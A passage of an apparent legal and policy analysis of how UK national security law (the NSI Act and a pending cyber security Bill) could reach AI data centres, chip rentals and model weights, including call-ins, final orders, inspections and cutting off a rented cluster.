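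Completing a purchase without the required approval or a reasonable excuse is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers can instead impose a civil penalty, which for a business can be up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The rules applied to five cases

| Deal | Is it a trigger event? | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a colocation company | Yes | Only if the company carries on a listed activity; the planned rules would cover all colocation companies |
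| Purchase of land for a new data centre | Yes | No |
| Long lease of a data hall | Almost certainly | No |
| Contract to rent AI chips | Depends on the contract | No |
| Licence or transfer of model weights | Yes, if the buyer gets a usable copy and the model has a UK connection | No |

#### A colocation company

An investor that buys all the shares in a British colocation company gains control of it. Under the current rules, the investor must check the company's contracts to see whether it has to notify the government. One contract to store data for a listed public authority could make approval compulsory, but a contract with a large AI developer would not do so by itself. The planned rules would be simpler, because running data centres for other organisations would be enough to require notification.

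The duty to notify would still depend on the form of the deal. If the investor bought the buildings, generators and customer contracts but left the company with the seller, it would be acquiring assets and would not have to notify. Ministers could call in the deal whether the investor bought the company or only its assets. Many investors would therefore notify voluntarily, since ministers could otherwise intervene after the investor had paid.

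A buyer who takes control of a data centre operator does not gain ownership of its tenants' chips or model weights, but would control the doors, cameras and electricity supply. Ministers could reasonably consider that control if a developer kept valuable models in the building.

#### Land for a new site

Buying even an empty field is a trigger event, because the buyer gains the right to use it. Ministers expect to be interested mainly in land that is, or is close to, a sensitive site. Sensitive sites include critical national infrastructure, so land next to an existing data centre could interest them, as could land beside a military base.

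Data centre developers often begin with an option, a right to buy the land later if they get planning permission and a grid connection. An option does not automatically mean that a purchase is in progress. Ministers must consider all the circumstances, including how likely the developer is to exercise the option. An option on a site with no prospect of power would be a weak basis for a call-in, but a much stronger one once a grid connection was agreed.

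#### A long lease of a data hall

A 15-year lease fits the definition closely because it gives the tenant an interest in land and the right to use the hall. The Bill's directions would probably not let ministers make an operator remove a foreign tenant merely because they distrusted it, but the lease gives them another way to examine that tenant if they act within the time limits.

The Act may cover a contract for space in a few racks, though this is less clear. The contract may be a service agreement that lets the operator move the customer's equipment around the building, but the customer still has a right in relation to the premises. Ministers would rarely have a reason to look at such a small deal.

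Whether ministers can review the renewal of a lease on the same terms is also arguable. The tenant can use the hall for longer, but perhaps not "to a greater extent" than before. If the renewal added a second hall, the tenant would clearly gain something new.

#### A contract to rent AI chips

AI chips are physical property, and a customer that rents a particular cluster for five years acquires a right to use it. If the customer alone decides what runs on those chips, ministers would have a strong case that it has gained control of them. If the contract is instead for a set amount of computing from a shared pool, the provider chooses the machines and can move the customer's work between them. The customer could then argue that it is buying a service and has no right over any particular chip.

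The definition sets no minimum duration for the right. A company that reserved eight chips for a weekend might cause a trigger event, but the rental would be over before ministers finished screening it. Even a large, month-long training run could end within the 30 working days allowed for screening. The Act is therefore better suited to long reservations than to computing rented by the hour.

A developer might also have material influence over a small cloud company without owning any shares, if it rented most of the company's capacity and had a contractual veto over its other customers.

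#### A licence or transfer of model weights

If a developer sells a model that is already in use in Britain and hands over the weights, the buyer gains control of a covered asset. A licence can have the same effect, because a right to use the information is enough. In a similar example from the government's statement, a university licenses AI research for robotics to a logistics company. The company's minority shareholders include an investment firm from a country whose government can access private companies' data. Ministers might well call in that deal.

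Online access is much harder to fit within the Act. A business that sends questions to a model benefits from the weights but never receives them and can't alter, copy or delete them. It arguably uses the software, which is also on the Act's list of examples, but a court would probably look for more control than that, because otherwise every business subscription to an online program would be a trigger event.

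When an American developer copies its own weights to a British data centre, as is common, there may be no acquisition. The developer owns the weights before and after the copy. Its cloud provider stores them but normally has no right to run the model for itself. If the developer licensed its British subsidiary to run the model, the subsidiary would technically gain a right, but ministers would have little reason to call that in unless the subsidiary had other shareholders or weaker security than its parent.

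### Building or running a site without a trigger event

Construction creates a new asset without taking control of an existing one. A company that has owned a warehouse since 2015 can turn it into a data centre without a trigger event involving the land. Buying chips for the building would technically be a trigger event, because the company would gain the right to use them. But if the company moved chips it already owned from its site in Ireland, ministers might have nothing to call in.

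The government warns in its statement that the review powers cover some new projects. For example, if a foreign company set up a British joint venture and transferred a partner's intellectual property or land into it, ministers could review the transfer even though the joint venture was new.

Running a facility is even less likely to be a trigger event. A developer that has rented a cluster for three years could replace a customer service model with one that can find flaws in banking software, without acquiring any new right. The developer's existing owner could give the engineers different instructions or move more of the work to Britain. If the owner's home country passed a law requiring companies to help its intelligence agencies, ministers would have more reason to worry about the cluster but no new acquisition to review.

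## What ministers can order in an ownership case, and what they have ordered

After calling in a deal, ministers can question the people involved, freeze the deal during the review, and then ban it or set conditions. By March 2026 they had blocked or unwound seven deals under the NSI Act. No published order appears to concern a data centre full of AI chips, but some telecoms, electricity and technology cases are similar enough to show what a buyer could expect.

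### Questions and freezes during a review

Ministers can demand documents through an information notice and require people to give evidence in person through an attendance notice. When a data centre operator is being sold, they might question the engineer who knows which tenants' equipment the new owner's staff could reach. Officials cannot search a building under the Act, so they depend on the answers they get.

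After calling in a deal for review, a minister can make an interim order freezing all or part of it. The order must be necessary and proportionate to prevent or reverse "pre-emptive action", meaning anything that might prejudice the review. It lapses when the review ends.

Interim orders are especially important for model weights, because a ban does little once the buyer has a copy. An order could forbid the seller to send the weights, or bar the buyer's engineers from the servers. But ministers have to know about the deal in time. If the parties didn't tell ministers about a licence and the developer sent the weights on the day it signed, ministers would have to trust the buyer to obey an order to delete them.

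### What a final order can require

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* sets a higher test for a final order than for a call-in. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal has created or would create a risk to national security, and must reasonably believe that the order is necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or reduce that risk. The minister must also consider any representations from the parties.

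An order that meets this test can require people to do or stop doing particular things, and can appoint somebody to run or supervise an activity. Ministers could therefore use one to put a government-approved auditor into a data centre. The order can bind the target company as well as the buyer, and can cover their conduct abroad if they have a sufficient connection to the UK, such as doing business there.

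Ministers' published orders have included requirements for information, physical and personnel security, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). A personnel security requirement could restrict work on certain systems to staff with security clearance. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes orders that kept hardware and manufacturing capacity in Britain for government programmes, and one that removed directors from the board of a sensitive subsidiary and added a government observer.

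| Condition | Published example | Possible equivalent at an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved companies may run the asset | XRE Alpha, an electricity project | A foreign investor owns the building, but an approved operator runs it |
| The buyer may receive only listed information | XRE Alpha | The investor sees the accounts but not the access logs |
| Capacity must stay in the UK | Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company | The buyer keeps an agreed number of chips in Britain |
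| The buyer's directors leave and an observer joins | A subsidiary in the Ligeance case | Officials attend board meetings about sensitive tenants |
| A special committee oversees sensitive work | Vodafone | A few vetted directors handle government contracts |
| The buyer must sell | Upp, a broadband company | The investor sells the operator to someone else |

The *XRE Alpha Final Order* is probably the best model for an order covering a data centre. Ministers were worried about the security of an important electricity asset and the services it provided to National Grid. They allowed the purchase, but only government-approved operators could manage the site's power sales and grid services, and the operator could share only a fixed list of information with the buyer. An investor that bought a colocation company on similar terms could collect rent without controlling access to the site or learning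 much about its tenants.

Conditions like these need checking for as long as they last. An investor could obey an information barrier for three years and then ask the operator for a customer list. An auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding the request if it was made by email, but a much smaller chance if two executives spoke privately. If the buyer could do serious harm with a single breach, such as copying a valuable model, ministers would have a better case for blocking the deal.

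Ministers must keep their orders under review and can vary or revoke them. A company can ask for a change, but ministers don't have to consider a request about a final order unless circumstances have changed materially. Ministers varied the order on the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in July 2026, more than two years after first publishing it in May 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of CK Hutchison’s 49% stake in Vodafone Three Holdings Limited* (2024).

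### Penalties for disobeying

Breaking an interim or final order carries the same maximum prison sentence and fine as completing a purchase without the required approval. If ministers choose a fine, they can add a daily penalty while the breach continues. They can also ask a court for an injunction, which would often be more useful than a fine if a buyer were about to move equipment or data abroad.

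The fines for ignoring an information or attendance notice are far smaller, at up to £30,000, or £15,000 a day, and well below the Bill's maximum for ignoring a notice from Ofcom. A £30,000 fine would matter little to a large cloud company. But refusing to comply with a notice under the NSI Act can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, and a buyer that wants its deal approved has a strong reason to answer.

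Ministers have not yet fined anyone for failing to notify a deal, according to White & Case. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reported that in 2025–26 officials identified 42 potential offences of completing a purchase without approval, and accepted assurances that the companies would prevent a repeat. That is a sensible response to an honest mistake over a complicated definition, but it gives little idea of how ministers would treat a buyer that deliberately hid a deal.

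### How often ministers intervene

Final orders are rare, and they haven't risen in step with notifications. In the table, each year runs from April to March.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 865 | 906 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Call-ins | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
| Final orders | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 1,324 notifications in the latest year, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were requests for ministers to validate deals that the parties should have notified earlier. Ministers also called in six deals that nobody had notified. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) counted 44 called-in deals that ministers cleared without conditions during the year and four that the parties abandoned.

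Ministers blocked only one deal, a joint venture between the British company Versarien and a Chinese investor. It would have transferred graphene technology and intellectual property with possible military uses, and ministers concluded that no conditions could address the risk, according to Katten (2026). Buyers linked to China featured in about 2% of accepted notifications but three of the nine final orders, and buyers linked to the UK featured in five.

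Data infrastructure was associated with three final orders and 27% of the 44 clearances, or about 12 deals. Roughly one in five of the data infrastructure reviews that reached a decision therefore ended in an order, compared with one in 23 for defence. The numbers are tiny and one deal can count in several sectors, but a buyer of data infrastructure whose deal is called in has more reason to expect conditions than the overall figures suggest.

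Clifford Chance does not list AI among the sectors for the year's final orders. Ministers called in at least one AI deal, because they called in deals from all of the 17 sectors except synthetic biology. These sector breakdowns don't show how many reviews involved AI chips, because the purchase of a cluster of chips might count as data infrastructure or computing hardware, or fall outside all 17 sectors.

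### The closest cases to AI computing

No title in the government's list of *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), last updated in April 2026, names an AI cluster or a specialist data centre company. Later decisions don't name one either. One of the most recent, published on 2 December, concerns Airbus's purchase of a British cyber security company (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Ultra Cyber Limited by Airbus Defence Limited* (2026)). Ministers may well have reviewed and cleared AI computing deals without publishing a notice, because the Act requires one only when they make, vary or revoke a final order.

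Several orders concern the networks that data centres depend on. They include orders on acquisitions of interests in RETN, which runs an international internet backbone, and on the purchase of Manx Telecom, which has a phone network and data centres on the Isle of Man. RETN was probably one of the year's three data infrastructure cases.

Ministers can intervene when an investor holds less than 25% of a company's shares, the first shareholding threshold, if the investor has material influence over the company. In 2024, e&, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates, had less than 15% of Vodafone's shares, but the two companies also had a strategic agreement that gave e& a place on Vodafone's board. Ministers treated the combination as material influence and required Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work.

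In July 2022, ministers blocked the University of Manchester from licensing its know-how for two vision-sensing chips, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to a Beijing company because the technology could have military uses. This is the closest case to one involving model weights, since no company was being sold and the university would have kept the information it licensed. Ministers could block a licence to copy a model in the same way, provided the developer had not already sent the file.

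### LetterOne and the other court challenge

The best-known order on digital infrastructure concerned Upp, which was building a fibre broadband network in the east of England. The investment group LetterOne bought Upp in January 2021. LetterOne's founders include Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, Russian businessmen whom Britain sanctioned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In December 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne to sell the whole company (*Acquisition of Upp Corporation Ltd by L1T FM Holdings UK Ltd*), and Virgin Media O2 bought it in 2023.

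LetterOne went to the High Court, in what Wedlake Bell's *Government scrutiny of inward investment three years on* (2025) called the first judicial review under the Act. It argued that a forced sale was disproportionate, that the process had been unfair and that it should have received compensation. The court rejected the claim in November 2024. It gave considerable weight to the minister's assessment of the risk, and found that LetterOne had a fair chance to put its case even though officials had kept some of their reasoning secret.

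The court also decided that LetterOne's right to property did not entitle it to compensation. The Act lets ministers, with the Treasury's consent, give financial help to a company affected by a final order, but no company has a right to it. An investor forced to sell a data centre would therefore keep the sale price and bear any loss, which could be large because bidders would know that the owner had to sell.

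A second challenge, over the Glasgow chip designer FTDI, also failed. Its Chinese-owned parent had bought 80.2% of the shares in December 2021, and ministers ordered it to sell them in 2024. The parent argued that ministers had missed the six-month deadline for calling in the deal, because a case officer had come across it in 2022. According to Forsters' *2:nil*, the court held that the six months began only in May 2023, when the head of the Investment Security Unit learned of the deal. The case officer's earlier knowledge was not enough, because somebody also had to realise that the deal might need investigating under the Act.

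That ruling helps ministers with AI deals, which officials may not recognise at first. If a case officer read about a long lease of a data hall in a trade magazine and saw no reason to act, ministers might still be able to call in the lease a year later, when someone realised what the tenant was running there. The tenant therefore cannot rely on publicity alone to prevent a late call-in.

FTDI's parent also complained about the reasons given in its order. The judge agreed that parts of them were "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", but found them sufficient for a national security decision. By July 2026 the same stake had a new buyer, Willow Vision, and ministers had made a final order on that purchase too (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026)).

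Both judgments came from the High Court, so the Court of Appeal is free to disagree with them. A company normally has 28 days to bring a similar claim, compared with up to three months for most judicial reviews.

### Investors' complaints about delay and secrecy

The complaint about delay is well supported, because officials are taking longer to accept notifications and so screening starts later. The wait rose from four working days in 2022–23 to seven in 2024–25 and 11 in 2025–26, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). An ordinary deal that ministers clear at the first stage can therefore take about eight weeks. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* (2026) links the slow start to concerns that the regime covers too many deals.

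Deals that end in a final order take much longer. Clifford Chance reported a median of 122 working days, or nearly six months, from notification to order. Only 99 of those days counted towards the statutory limits, because demands for information paused the count for the rest.

The government made every screening decision within the legal deadline of 30 working days, but a company buying AI chips may care more about the total wait. Ministers have acknowledged that processing has slowed and say they are dealing with it. They also plan to exempt some internal reorganisations, which would free officials to look at more important cases.

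The complaint about secrecy is harder to judge. Goodwin calls the process a "black box" because officials say little to the parties during a review and publish nothing about deals they clear. The notice of a final order must identify the deal, name who must comply, and summarise the order and the reasons for it (*National Security and Investment Act 2021*), but ministers can leave out sensitive details. The FTDI judgment confirms that the reasons can contain little detail.

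Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because explaining exactly why ministers distrusted a buyer might reveal an intelligence source. But that doesn't justify publishing so little about the deals they clear. Investors could have learned something from the dozen or so data infrastructure deals that passed without conditions in 2025–26, and the government could describe such cases without naming the companies. Without such examples, a cautious fund may avoid a harmless deal. Goodwin thinks buyers' reluctance to attempt risky deals may already help explain why final orders are so rare.

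A change of government adds to the uncertainty. RUSI's September commentary argued that investors cannot yet tell which capabilities Burnham's ministers will decide Britain must control. AI computing is an obvious candidate, and a buyer cannot tell from any of the published orders what conditions ministers would want.

### Foreign owners who are already here

Ministers cannot use these powers on a purchase completed before 12 November 2020. For example, between 2016 and 2019 Chinese investors took control, in stages, of Global Switch, which ran two large data centres in London's Docklands. Under the NSI Act, ministers could have reviewed a later sale or a new investor, but not those purchases.

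An owner can also become more worrying after ministers have cleared its purchase, even if it acquires nothing new. Ministers can still enforce, and perhaps tighten, any conditions they attached to the original deal, but if they cleared it without conditions, they normally have nothing to vary.

Ministers needed a new law to control the existing owner of British Steel. Jingye, a Chinese company, had bought it in March 2020, before the NSI Act could apply. In April 2025 ministers feared that Jingye was about to let the Scunthorpe blast furnaces go out, so they recalled Parliament on a Saturday. It passed an Act that day letting them direct steel companies to keep their plants running. Parliament could do the same for data centres, but the law might come too late, because an owner can copy data in minutes, while a blast furnace takes days to cool.

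The Liberal Democrats raised the problem of existing owners during the Bill's passage. In the June debate, Victoria Collins spoke for a new clause that would have given ministers six months to publish a review of foreign state ownership among companies regulated under the NIS rules. Ministers would have had to count the companies wholly or partly owned by foreign states, assess whether an owner could force them to allow spying, and decide whether the Bill's national security directions were adequate. MPs did not vote on the clause.

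The review would have been a modest step. It would have created no new power, and it would have covered states and state-controlled companies but not private owners. A private company can be just as exposed to pressure from its home government. The review also would not have covered an AI developer that only rented chips, unless the developer fell into one of the Bill's categories.

Narayan had already answered the same proposal in committee in February, where it appeared as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 15* (2026). According to Parallel Parliament, the minister gave three reasons for rejecting it:

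- checking the owners of many thousands of companies within six months would take too many resources;
- a published review would show adversaries where Britain was vulnerable;
- ministers could use national security directions against a threat, whoever was behind it.

The first reason is weak for data centres, because a few operators dominate the market and officials could check their owners in a few weeks. The second is a good argument against publishing everything, but ministers could have offered the sensitive parts to the Intelligence and Security Committee in private.

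The third reason is the most important, and it is partly right. Once the Bill is law, a minister could direct an operator to keep its owner's staff away from the door controls if those staff threatened the security of its systems. But a national security direction binds the regulated company, not its shareholders, so it could not make the owner sell its shares. Refusing to sell computing to the NHS, or closing a site Britain needed, might also not cause the compromise of the company's systems that a direction requires.

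A new acquisition can give ministers another chance to use the NSI Act. The government's list includes an unusual order about an 80-megawatt battery site at Immingham, where a company gained control through the grant of an electricity generation licence. A data centre needs no such licence, but its owner needs new chips every few years, and buying them can be a trigger event. Any order would have to address the risk created by the new chips, so it would be a poor way to force the sale of a building the company had owned for a decade.

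## What each power could reach in a rented AI cluster

An order is useful only if the company that receives it can carry it out, and in a rented AI cluster several companies each control a different part. In a hypothetical case, a British operator runs a 50 MW site near London with five equal halls. An American cloud company leases four of them for 15 years and fills them with its own AI chips, while a bank rents the fifth. An American AI developer has reserved most of the cloud company's chips for three years and uses them to run its model for business customers in Britain and the rest of Europe.

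At 120 kW a rack, the four halls have room for more than 20,000 chips. The site is far above the Bill's threshold, so the operator would be regulated. The cloud company also rents out chips by the hour from the same halls, so the cloud rules probably apply to it. This example assumes that no regulator supervises the developer.

Officials might want to learn about a breach, inspect the machines, cut off the cluster, obtain the model weights or stop a sale of the site. The text of the Bill or the NSI Act settles some questions about whether they could. Other answers are only probable because the wording is open to argument, and a few points are untested. Even the settled answers about the Bill assume that Parliament keeps the relevant clause.

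### Who controls the power, keys, logs and weights

Under a typical lease for large data halls, the operator supplies power, cooling and building security, and the tenant owns the computing equipment. The operator can cut power to a hall and usually runs the cables that connect tenants to telecoms companies. It controls the outer doors, though a large tenant often has its own locks on its halls. The operator may enter the halls for maintenance or in an emergency, but its staff don't normally touch a tenant's machines unless asked. It logs who enters and how much power each hall uses.

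The cloud company controls the servers, storage and network equipment in its halls. It can restart a machine or suspend a customer's account, even from another continent. Its logs record logins, changes to the system and large movements of data.

The developer owns the weights and decides which software runs on the chips it rents. It usually has the only detailed record of what customers asked the model and what the model did. The developer or the cloud company may hold the encryption keys, depending on the service the developer chose.

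Cloud contracts normally allow for government orders. Under Amazon's standard agreement, for example, the company may access or disclose a customer's content when the law or a binding government order requires it, but must tell the customer unless doing so would be unlawful. A developer renting thousands of chips would negotiate its own terms, but no contract can exempt the cloud company from the law.

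### What the operator can see when data is encrypted

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data at rest, such as a stored weights file, is normally encrypted on the drive. If the operator unplugged a drive, it could not read the contents, which would probably be only fragments of the model because cloud storage spreads large files over many drives.

Data is encrypted before it leaves the building, but a telecoms company carrying it can still see which network addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. The operator usually sees less because it has no monitoring equipment on its tenants' links.

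Data is harder to protect while it is being processed, because the chips have to calculate with unencrypted numbers. On an ordinary server, the cloud company's most trusted administrators could in principle read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. Nvidia introduced it for AI chips with the H100, which blocks the host computer from reading the chip's memory and encrypts data sent to it. The later Blackwell generation also protects the links between chips. The hardware can produce a signed statement of what software it is running, which the developer can check before releasing a key.

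This protects the weights mainly against other software and remote administrators. Chip makers generally don't promise that it will withstand physical tampering, so locks and guards still matter.

Power data is the operator's most useful evidence about the computing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall in step. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025 because they can cause problems for the electricity grid. When a cluster answers customers' questions, its power use is more likely to follow the working day. The operator could probably distinguish training from answering questions, but could not identify the model or read the questions.

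### When the developer holds the keys abroad

Amazon and Google let customers keep their encryption keys in a separate system outside the cloud. If the developer kept its keys in California, a server near London would have to send a request to the key system there before it could decrypt the weights file. If the request was denied, the file would stay encrypted.

An order for the cloud company to decrypt the file would then fail even if the company were willing to comply, so officials would have to approach the developer. The developer could also shut down its British service from abroad by withholding the keys, even if ministers objected.

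Servers that have already loaded the weights can usually keep running without the key until they restart. If the operator cut the power, the copy in the chips' memory would disappear, and possibly nobody in Britain could read the copy in storage. Officials who want to study a misbehaving model should weigh that risk before ordering a shutdown.

### Learning about a breach

If an intruder stole an engineer's password and copied the weights from the cloud company's storage, the operator would probably not notice. The cloud company should have a record of the login and the transfer, and would have to report the theft to the Information Commission if it knew about it and the impact in Britain was significant.

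The original Bill required cloud companies to consider whether data relating to their users had been compromised. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that the government had since widened the range of data companies must consider. Stolen weights would therefore probably count, although the theft would still need to have a significant impact in Britain.

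The Commission or the NCSC could use the cloud company's report to warn other regulated companies, such as the operator, but this provision does not cover an unregulated developer. The cloud company would have to warn the developer itself. As Business Quarter pointed out, a real warning that tells staff to change their passwords can look very like a fraud. The two companies should therefore agree in advance how to confirm that a warning is real.

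If nobody reported the theft, the Commission could send the cloud company an information notice asking for its logs. Ministers would have a wider power under clause 46 of the Bill that the UK Parliament published in November 2025. They could demand information from any "person", regulated or not, while still deciding whether to give a national security direction. This power would expressly cover information stored abroad. The practical obstacle is that companies delete old logs, which a notice can't recover, although it can make a company start keeping records.

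Whether clause 46 would bind a developer that keeps its staff and records in California is untested. The clause covers information held abroad but doesn't specify whether the person who must provide it can also be abroad. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American company with no business in Britain, hand over documents it kept abroad. Ministers would have a better case than the Serious Fraud Office had, because the Bill mentions information held abroad and the developer sells to British customers.

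The October amendment on AI incidents may reach the developer more directly, but it is also untested because, as Telecompaper reported, it still depends on secondary legislation.

### Inspecting the machines

Ofcom would inspect the operator, whose staff could unlock the building, demonstrate the cooling controls and hand over door records. The text is clear that an inspection could cover all of these. No one has tested whether Ofcom's power over the operator would also let inspectors enter the four leased halls.

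The Information Commission has a better route to the chips, because the NIS Regulations already let it inspect regulated cloud companies. It could probably inspect this cluster, because the cloud company runs part of it as an ordinary cloud service. The argument would be weaker if the developer had reserved every chip in the four halls. In an inspection, the company could log in to its management systems and show inspectors who can copy a customer's files.

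A minister who had given the cloud company a direction could send inspectors to check that it had complied. Under clause 47, the inspectors could require the company to preserve and produce information "accessible from the premises". This wording clearly covers a log stored in Virginia that an engineer near London can open, but not the Virginia server itself.

But the cloud company may be managed largely from America. A cloud company with its main office abroad must name a representative in Britain whom the Commission or GCHQ can contact, but that person may be a lawyer with no experience of operating servers.

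Inspectors would learn more by watching the cloud company's staff check a running server than by removing it for examination, because unplugging it would erase its memory and leave only the encrypted drives. If the server used confidential computing, inspectors still could not read the model's weights, but they could ask for the chip's signed statement of what software was running and compare it with what the developer said it was using.

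### Cutting off the cluster

The operator could disconnect the cluster faster than anyone else in Britain could take a more targeted step against it. Its engineers could turn off the mains and back-up power to the four halls while leaving the bank's hall on, or unplug the cables that link the four halls to the outside world. Either step would also cut off the cloud company's other customers in those halls. The cloud company could cut off only the developer by suspending its account or blocking its network traffic.

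If intruders had taken over the cloud company's management systems, a minister could probably give the company a national security direction to suspend the developer. Under the original clause 43, a direction can require a company to disable goods or facilities. The clause also covers dangers that don't involve an essential service, so ministers could rely on the risk of a hostile state stealing the model, even if no hospital used it. They would still have to show that the direction was proportionate.

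A direction would probably be unlawful if the systems were sound and ministers only distrusted the developer, because there would be no compromise to address. Howse reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The government rejected the kill switch a week later.

If a direction conflicts with a cloud company's regulatory duty, clause 44 lets a minister notify the company that the duty does not apply, to the extent of the conflict. For example, if suspending the developer delayed a report the cloud company owed to a regulator, the minister could excuse the delay. The clause covers duties under British legislation. It does not cancel the company's lease or its contract with the developer, and it probably does not override American law.

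### How quickly the work could move to another country

A developer with customers across Europe probably has copies of its weights in several countries. It could send new requests to Ireland within minutes, and the extra distance would add only about a hundredth of a second to each answer. If it had no copy there, it could send two terabytes of weights over a 100-gigabit connection in about three minutes at full speed. Loading them into the chips would take a little longer.

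Finding free chips would be much harder. If the site in Ireland were already busy, the developer would have to slow its service, turn some customers away or stop other work to make room. Replacing 20,000 chips at short notice might be impossible.

Training is even harder to move. A saved copy of a half-trained model includes extra numbers that the training process needs, so a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes. Copying it over the same connection would still take only about 20 minutes. But the developer would then need thousands of chips joined by a very fast network, and might wait months for them if it had no spare cluster of its own. It would lose little completed work, because training systems save their progress regularly. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, and restarted each time.

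The government's argument against a kill switch, as relayed by Slashdot, is therefore weaker for a training run than for a finished model. Cutting off a British cluster could delay a training run by weeks or months, unless the developer had another cluster ready. A minister could also order the cloud company to block large transfers before anyone disconnected the chips, but that wouldn't help if the developer had already saved a copy of the model in America.

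### Obtaining the weights

Officials seeking a model's weights would most likely demand them from the cloud company, using an information notice or a national security direction. No one has tested whether either power could lawfully require a full copy. The legal text does not expressly exclude weights, but any demand needs a security reason. Interception law and emergency requisition are separate powers with their own legal tests.

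If the cloud company held the keys, it could decrypt the file and copy it in minutes. If the developer held them, the cloud company could supply only encrypted data, and the operator would get the same by removing the drives. These technical outcomes are fairly certain, although the law is unclear.

To use a readable file of the weights, officials would also need the developer's software, which specifies how the numbers fit together and how to run them across many chips. A skilled team might write its own version, but officials who demanded only "the weights" could receive a file they could not immediately use.

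The remaining option is to ask the developer. The developer could send everything from California without anyone needing access to the London site, or it could refuse and argue that the British notice does not bind it. American law might also forbid the transfer. For most purposes, a test on the developer's own computers would be enough.

### Stopping a sale of the site

Suppose a foreign investment fund agrees to buy the operator. Stopping the sale is the only one of the five aims that ministers could pursue entirely under powers already in force. The legislation clearly allows them to call in the deal and, if it meets the tests for a final order, block it. The order would go to the fund and the seller, who could easily comply before completion by not transferring the shares.

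Ministers would probably have trouble finding out about the deal in time, because the current rules would not require the fund to notify them on account of either the AI cluster or the bank's hall. They could still call the deal in later, but by then the fund's staff might have spent months inside the site.

If the fund bought the data centre, the cloud company's 15-year lease would normally continue, and the developer would go on running its model. The fund would control the building but would not hold any encryption keys.

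Encryption therefore weakens the case for blocking the sale over data theft and strengthens the case for conditions on physical access. Ministers could probably require an approved company to run the site and keep the fund's staff out of the leased halls. Such conditions would not stop the fund from trying to close the site for commercial reasons, so ministers might also require it to maintain the power supply. No published order appears to deal with an AI cluster, so how ministers would balance these risks is untested.

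### The five aims compared

The legal status in the table is the position on 6 December 2026.

| Aim | Legal basis | Legal status | Practical reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about a breach | Incident reports and information notices | In force in a narrower form for the cloud company; wider duties await Royal Assent, and some also need regulations | Settled: officials could demand existing logs from the operator and the cloud company. Untested: whether a minister could compel a developer based abroad |
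| Inspect the machines | Regulation 16 of the NIS Regulations; clause 47 of the Bill | Regulation 16 is in force for regulated cloud companies; powers over the operator and under clause 47 await Royal Assent | Settled: Ofcom could inspect the operator's own systems. Probable: the Information Commission can inspect the servers. Untested: Ofcom's entry to the leased halls |
| Cut off the cluster | National security direction | Awaiting Royal Assent | Probable: ministers could order this if the cloud company's systems were compromised, but not merely because they distrusted the developer. A finished model could soon run abroad |
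| Obtain the weights | No clear power; officials might try an information notice or a direction | Information notices are in force in a narrower form for the cloud company; wider notices and directions await Royal Assent | Untested: whether either could require a full copy. Probable: companies in Britain could supply only scrambled files if the developer held the keys |
| Stop a sale of the site | Final order under the NSI Act | In force | Settled: ministers can block the sale if it meets the Act's tests. Probable: the developer's work would continue either way |
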